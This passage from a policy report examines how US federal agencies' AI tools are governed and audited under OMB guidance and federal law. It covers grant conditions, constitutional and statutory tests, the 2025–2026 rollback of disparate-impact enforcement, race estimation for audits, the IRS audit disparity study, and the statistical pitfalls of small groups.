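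Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the guidance a generally positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he told FedScoop that a tool can significantly affect an outcome and still fall outside the high-impact category, and cited applicant evaluation as the "most striking example".

Some protections apply however a use is classified. Agencies must verify that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly and are accessible to people with disabilities. They must also keep each hiring action auditable and leave existing routes for reconsideration open. Kupor also tells agencies to document every decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, which settles one ambiguity in practice. The model form calls for the specific facts of the workflow, which should produce better explanations than the single sentence the Justice Department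 used for 32 tools.

As with face recognition leads, an agency could test its claim by giving some officials the files without the AI's output. If officials with and without the output disagree more often than two officials normally do, the agency should revisit its classification, as OPM's model form provides.

### States and other grantees

M-25-21 does not apply to federal grants, so it does not require a state to test its own AI for screening Medicaid or food stamp applications, even though the federal government pays much of the cost. SSA, by contrast, is responsible for its own fast-track model even when a state office handles the claim.

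Federal agencies can write AI rules into the terms of their grants, but few have. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, collected 40,514 funding announcements that agencies outside defense and intelligence issued between 2009 and 2024. They searched for terms such as "machine learning" and read the 633 matches, of which 407 funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it. Only nine grant programs had conditions or judging criteria specific to AI.

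The study covers discretionary grants, for which agencies choose the recipients, but not programs such as Medicaid, where a formula largely determines what each state receives. It therefore cannot show how often those programs set AI conditions. A keyword search also misses grants whose recipients use AI that the announcement did not mention.

Public housing officials bought security cameras with grants from a crime prevention program at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Some used the cameras to track tenants with face recognition or to find lease violations that could justify evictions. When members of Congress objected, HUD found that the officials had broken no rules. It banned automated surveillance in future grants, but agencies can rarely add conditions to a grant after the funding begins.

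OMB probably left this gap on purpose. M-24-10 also exempted grants, although advocacy groups had asked OMB to include them. Caution is reasonable, since a small nonprofit may not be able to afford the testing expected of a federal department. But an agency could limit grant conditions to AI that affects people's benefits, housing or liberty, and pay for the testing as part of the grant. The National Institute of Justice took a step in this direction in January 2025 by requiring applicants for a research grant on AI in criminal justice to identify potential risks to safety and rights.

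## Auditing a system for compliance with the law

An AI system can have all seven of OMB's safeguards and still break the law. For example, a hiring tool could do well in testing but reject people whose disability makes them type slowly. A legal audit therefore has to check the system against the Constitution and federal statutes as well as M-25-21. The evidence it needs depends on the law, because a gap between two groups' results matters a great deal under some laws and very little under others.

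### What each law requires

| Law | What a challenger must show | Are statistics enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | The agency classified people by race or another protected trait, or acted for a discriminatory purpose | Rarely, but they can be evidence of purpose |
| Due process | The agency took away something the Constitution protects without fair notice or a fair hearing | No, but error rates help show that a procedure is unfair |
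| Administrative Procedure Act | A final decision was arbitrary, broke another law or skipped a required procedure | Sometimes, if the agency ignored them |
| Privacy Act | The agency mishandled records about the person | Usually not, because the person's own file matters most |
| Rehabilitation Act | The agency denied a disabled person meaningful access or a reasonable accommodation | Not needed, since one person's experience can be enough |
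| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | An employer discriminated intentionally, or used a practice with an unjustified disparate impact | They can establish an impact, but the employer can justify it |

The Fifth Amendment requires federal agencies to provide equal protection. A neutral policy does not violate this requirement just because it affects one race more than another, as the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, explains in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Supreme Court established this rule in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a written test for police recruits in the District of Columbia. Black applicants failed the test about four times as often as white applicants, but the Court upheld it because nobody had proved a discriminatory purpose.

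The racial disparities in PATTERN, the risk score for federal prisoners, probably do not violate equal protection by themselves. Its separate versions for men and women are easier to challenge because they explicitly classify people by sex. The Justice Department would have to show that using separate versions substantially serves an important goal, such as not overestimating women's risk.

An auditor may not need statistics if a model uses race or ethnicity as an input, as VA's Care Assessment Needs score did in 2024 and may still do. Courts apply strict scrutiny when race plays a role in a government decision, so VA would have to prove that its use of race was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Better care for very sick patients might qualify as a compelling interest, but VA would also need evidence that the model could not predict as well without race.

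Due process can require more than OMB does. OMB tells agencies to offer appeals "when appropriate", but no memorandum can excuse an agency from a hearing that the Constitution requires. The Supreme Court's main test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about Social Security disability benefits. Courts weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
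- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

An AI tool's measured error rate is direct evidence on the second *Mathews* factor, the risk of an erroneous deprivation. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court ruled that Idaho's tool for setting disabled people's Medicaid budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process. Due process protection is clearest for people who already receive a benefit, and weaker for someone seeking a discretionary loan. The *Mathews* test does not specifically require an agency to disclose that it used AI, so a claimant would have to argue that they could not contest the decision without knowing that AI was used.

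Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must consider the relevant evidence and explain how it supports the decision. If the home-repair loan program denied loans because of the flag alone, even though its own test showed that 64% of flagged applicants were honest, a court could well find those denials arbitrary. The ranking itself would be harder to challenge, because courts generally review only final actions, and choosing which file to investigate is usually a preliminary step.

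The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep the records they use in decisions accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair. Its rule on computer matching is stricter than anything in M-25-21. Before an agency cuts a federal benefit because two databases disagree, it generally has to verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and let them respond. But the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and agencies can exempt many law enforcement records. Someone who sues for damages over an inaccurate record must also prove that the violation was intentional or willful.

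Finally, the Rehabilitation Act covers disability in federal programs and federal employment. If a voice-based identity check locks out a man with a speech impairment, the agency cannot defend itself by showing that the check works for 99% of callers. It normally has to offer him another way to access the service.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the same statistics can be evidence for either claim.

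A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps. Suppose a federal agency's résumé tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants:

1. The applicants show that the tool caused the gap.
2. The agency shows that the scores are related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that the agency refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

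The Trump administration began withdrawing federal support for this kind of liability in February 2025, when a Justice Department memo narrowed its use and enforcement, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Further changes followed:

| Date | Change | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 tells agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority | Everyone who relies on federal enforcement |
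| 10 December 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules under Title VI | Organizations that it funds |
| 2026 | The Transportation and Education Departments do the same | Organizations that they fund |
| 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission stops bringing disparate-impact cases | Companies, including AI vendors |
| 9 June 2026 | The Office of Legal Counsel interprets Title VII narrowly | Employers and job applicants |
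| 8 December 2026 | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) votes to rescind its guidelines on hiring tests | Employers and job applicants |

According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the order also directed the Justice Department and the EEOC, which enforces job discrimination law, to review their current cases, and directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws.

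Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. In its new rule, the Department of Justice (2025) argued that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination and called its own past enforcement of the disparate-impact provisions "minimal and sporadic". The end of that enforcement is still significant, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under those provisions, which left only the government to enforce them. The Department of Transportation adopted a similar rule, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the same change for schools in July. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* covers the Federal Trade Commission's decision.

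These changes matter less for federal agencies' own AI than they appear to. Title VI applies to recipients of federal funds, such as a state that uses AI to screen Medicaid applications, not to a federal agency running its own program. Racial disparities in a federal fraud or audit model were already hard to challenge without proof of intent. For those tools, losing M-24-10's requirement to look for and reduce disparities between groups probably mattered more.

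Federal hiring is different because Title VII covers it. Neither the order nor the legal opinion repealed the statute, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) confirms that employers can still be liable. But the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the law would make disparate impact cases much harder to win. The office considers selection procedures such as aptitude tests presumptively job-related, and thinks an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Courts do not have to accept this reading, but it could still affect people rejected for federal jobs, because their complaints go through the agency and often the EEOC before reaching a court.

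SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC approved a final rule to rescind the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The vote was 2–1, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which generally treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. They also gave employers a recognized way to defend a test by validating it, as Ogletree Deakins notes, and the rescission removes it. An auditor can still calculate the ratio, but the commission no longer backs 80% as a warning level.

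### What to do about a disparity

An agency that finds a gap between groups can face legal trouble if it corrects the gap the wrong way. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

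Under the same opinion, refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can be evidence of discrimination, but choosing it because of the smaller disparity might also be unlawful. An agency's safest response is to look for mistakes in the system. For example, if a fraud model wrongly flags many Black applicants because it misreads addresses in apartment buildings, the agency can fix the address data for everyone and justify the repair by the gain in accuracy, regardless of the effect on the racial gap.

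Measuring disparities remains legal, and agencies have good reasons to keep doing it. The Department of Justice kept its rule that funding recipients should have racial data available, and said such data can help prove intentional discrimination. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance recommended that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. OMB also lists discriminatory outputs among the sources of AI risk in M-25-21. An agency that doesn't measure disparities could miss an ordinary error and would have little evidence to offer if someone sued.

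### Inferring race from names and addresses

Many agencies do not ask for people's race, so they can't directly compare results. Researchers often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black. Someone with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of everyone else. The odds that this person is Black are 0.4 × 0.03 to 0.6 × 0.01, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. A newer version of this method also uses first names.

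The method assumes that, within each racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live, which is only roughly true. It also tends to misclassify people who live where few others share their race, such as a Black family in a mostly white suburb. It is therefore much better for estimating group averages than for labeling individuals.

Even group averages can mislead. Imagine two neighborhoods of 1,000 taxpayers each, one 80% Black and the other 20%. If the tax agency audits 2% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, it audits 18 people in the mostly Black neighborhood and 12 in the other. A researcher who knows only the neighborhoods could analyze these figures in two ways:

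- **Weighting.** Counting each person as 80% or 20% Black gives audit rates of 1.68% and 1.32%. The ratio appears to be 1.3, when it is really 2.
- **Extrapolating.** Extending the trend to an entirely Black and an entirely non-Black neighborhood gives the correct 2% and 1%. But it would exaggerate the gap if living in a mostly Black neighborhood raised everyone's chance of an audit.

The true value lies between the two estimates under conditions that researchers can partly check. If the law allows, an agency can get better data by matching its files to records in which people stated their own race, such as census responses or some states' voter rolls. In either case, statisticians should keep the results out of case files so that nobody can use race in a decision.

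NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC also voted on 8 December to stop collecting yearly figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers. The change does not cover federal agencies' staff records, but it removes one way to compare companies that use the same hiring software.

### Racial disparities in IRS audits

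The best-known use of this approach is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025), by Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues. The team, which included Treasury Department staff, analyzed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the team estimated it from names and addresses. They checked this method using voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race when they register.

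They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range comes from the two methods described above for calculating the gap. An important cause was that the IRS audited Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, more often than other claimants.

The researchers then used random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants of the credit. Their rates tended to rise when a model was designed to minimize the share of audits that find no error, or to focus on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. The first goal favors returns that probably contain some mistake, however small, over returns that might hide a large amount of unpaid tax. The choice of goal can therefore create a racial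 gap even if the model doesn't use race as an input.

The researchers first released their results in January 2023. That May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than would be expected given their share of the population. In September, Werfel said the IRS would substantially reduce audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits, and was changing how it selected cases.

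The disparity probably did not violate equal protection, because the study found no evidence that the IRS intended it. Title VI does not cover the IRS's own audits. The study still gave the IRS a good reason to change its methods, since the simulations suggested that it could find more unpaid tax without auditing Black claimants more often than others. An agency that measured only what the law required would not have found this possible improvement.

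### Outcomes known only for the people selected

An agency usually learns whether someone cheated only if it investigates them, so auditors often compare hit rates, the share of investigations in each group that find a violation. A lower hit rate in one group seems to show that the agency investigates people in that group on weaker evidence.

Comparing groups' hit rates, the share of audits that find a serious error, can give the wrong answer about bias. Suppose an agency audits every tax return with at least a 50% chance of a serious error. In one group, half of the audited returns have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance, so 70% of audits find an error. In another group, every audited return has a 55% chance, so 55% of audits find one. The lower hit rate suggests bias against the second group, even though the agency used the same cutoff for both. Hit rates can also be equal when the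 cutoffs differ.

Random audits are the best remedy, but they burden honest people. A less burdensome option is to compare cases just above the cutoff in each group, which a biased cutoff would affect most. If the agency assigns files to investigators at random, auditors can also compare strict and lenient investigators to see what the strict ones' extra investigations find. Neither comparison shows what happens among people whom nobody would investigate.

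### Secret models and changing versions

Title VII normally requires applicants who claim discrimination to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. Vendors often refuse to reveal how a model works, so applicants may be unable to say which part of it caused the disparity. The statute partly addresses this problem by allowing a court to treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

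Secrecy can also expose an agency to legal challenges. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the use of scores from a vendor's secret formula in decisions about their jobs. The judge let their due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge wrote that if the secrecy made a fair hearing impossible, the remedy was to stop the district's policy while leaving the vendor's trade secrets intact. A federal agency could face the same outcome, so it should negotiate access for auditors before it signs a contract.

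In a lawsuit, a judge can order a vendor to show the model to experts who must keep it confidential. Job applicants can sometimes sue the vendor as well. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

Without such an order, auditors can use black-box tests. They could submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the recommendation changes. A difference would be good evidence that the tool responds to names. But finding no difference would not rule out discrimination, because the tool could still be using ZIP codes or schools as proxies for race.

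A model may also change before an audit ends. The IRS study appeared about eight years after taxpayers filed the returns it examined, and the agency could easily have changed its selection methods by then. An agency can keep a working copy of each version of a model, in addition to logging which version handled each case. Auditors should say which version they tested and repeat their main tests on the current one.

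Retiring a model does not necessarily end a legal dispute. Courts can continue a case if the agency might resume the practice, and people harmed by the old version may still be entitled to a new decision. Outside auditors have difficulty following a tool from year to year because the public inventory often has no permanent identifier for it.

### When a group is too small to measure

Auditors use both ratios and significance tests to judge a gap, and the two can disagree. For two groups of *m* and *n* people with approval rates *a* and *b*, and an overall approval rate *p*, a common test is:

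z = (a − b) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n))

A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning a gap this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the true rates were equal.

| Larger or first group | Comparison group | Ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 approved (60%) | 45 of 100 approved (45%) | 0.75 | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 600 of 1,000 approved (60%) | 9 of 20 approved (45%) | 0.75 | 1.35 | Yes | No |
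| 6,000 of 10,000 approved (60%) | 5,800 of 10,000 approved (58%) | 0.97 | 2.9 | No | Yes |

With only 20 people in the comparison group, the result does not show that the system is fair. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 37 percentage points against the group to 7 points in its favor. If the true gap were 15 points, a test this small would detect it only about a quarter of the time. If an agency reports "no significant disparity" without giving the group's size, readers may therefore miss a serious problem.

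The two-point gap for the very large groups is as statistically clear as the 15-point gap in the first row, but it may be too small to matter in practice. Auditors should therefore decide in advance how large a gap would concern them.

An agency can sometimes get a clearer answer by combining years. If it saw the same rates in five consecutive years, with 1,000 people in one group and 20 in the other each year, z would rise to about 3.0. Combining the years makes sense only if the model and the types of applicant stayed similar. Otherwise, the agency should compare people within each year or version and then combine those comparisons.

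Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real disparities exist, at least one will look significant 64% of the time. The auditor should choose the most important comparisons beforehand and retest any surprising result on new cases.

When a group is very small, reading the files may be the best approach. Eleven of the 20 people in the table were refused, and a reviewer could examine all 11 refusals, alongside similar cases from the larger group, in a day or two. If four of the refusals resulted from misreading the same kind of document, the agency would have found a fault that a significance test could not establish.

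### Who can audit, and what they can compel

| Who | What they can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency reviewers | Nothing under M-25-21, though an agency can give them more power | They depend on the agency they are reviewing |
| Inspectors general | Agency records, and documents from contractors by subpoena | They can only recommend changes |
| GAO | Agency records, by lawsuit if necessary | It can only recommend changes |
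| Congress | Documents and testimony by subpoena, and changes in law or funding | It usually needs the majority's support |
| Courts | Evidence from both sides, and an end to an unlawful practice | Someone with a legal right to sue must bring a case |
| Outside researchers | Records under the Freedom of Information Act | Agencies can withhold trade secrets and many law enforcement details |

Inspectors general probably have the best combination of access and independence for examining a single system, but they cannot switch it off. SBA's inspector general could conclude that the Palantir pilot was high-impact but could not reclassify it. Their independence also has limits. President Trump dismissed inspectors general at more than a dozen agencies in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

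GAO can compare many agencies, but it has to persuade them to act on its recommendations. Its 2023 review of federal AI made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, ten of which fully agreed. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy rejected a recommendation to tell agencies which of them had to follow certain AI rules, and by July 2024 it had not told GAO of any action. Many agencies that had agreed had not finished the work by then.

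Researchers depend even more on cooperation. The IRS study was possible because the team had access to confidential tax data, which a public records request would not have provided. By contrast, EFF had to sue to obtain its records on Medicare's WISeR program.

Only a court can order an agency to stop using a system because it is illegal. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 makes such an order hard to get because it gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by an untested tool needs to show a violation of another law. The missing test could then be evidence that the agency acted arbitrarily.

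Recent cases show that a person's ability to sue depends heavily on the defendant and the timing. The Kentucky man arrested after a face recognition match could sue the detective under a statute that covers state and local officials. No equivalent statute covers federal officers, and the Supreme Court has sharply limited damages suits against them for constitutional violations. Someone wrongly arrested by a federal agent on the same evidence might have to seek damages from the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act.

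Courts may also let a disputed practice continue while they decide whether it is legal. In June 2025, the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting team, to use Social Security records during a lawsuit over privacy and administrative law. The case concerned access to data, not an AI decision, but a similar order could let an agency keep running a disputed AI tool for years.

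Congress could make the safeguards easier to enforce by putting them into a statute. The PREPARED for AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2024, would have required agencies to classify their AI by risk and to test and monitor the riskier uses. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The more recent bill on SBA's AI, which a House committee approved, concerns yearly reports to Congress. Even a broader statute would not let people sue unless Congress expressly allowed it, or at least made the duties specific enough for a court to enforce under the Administrative Procedure Act.
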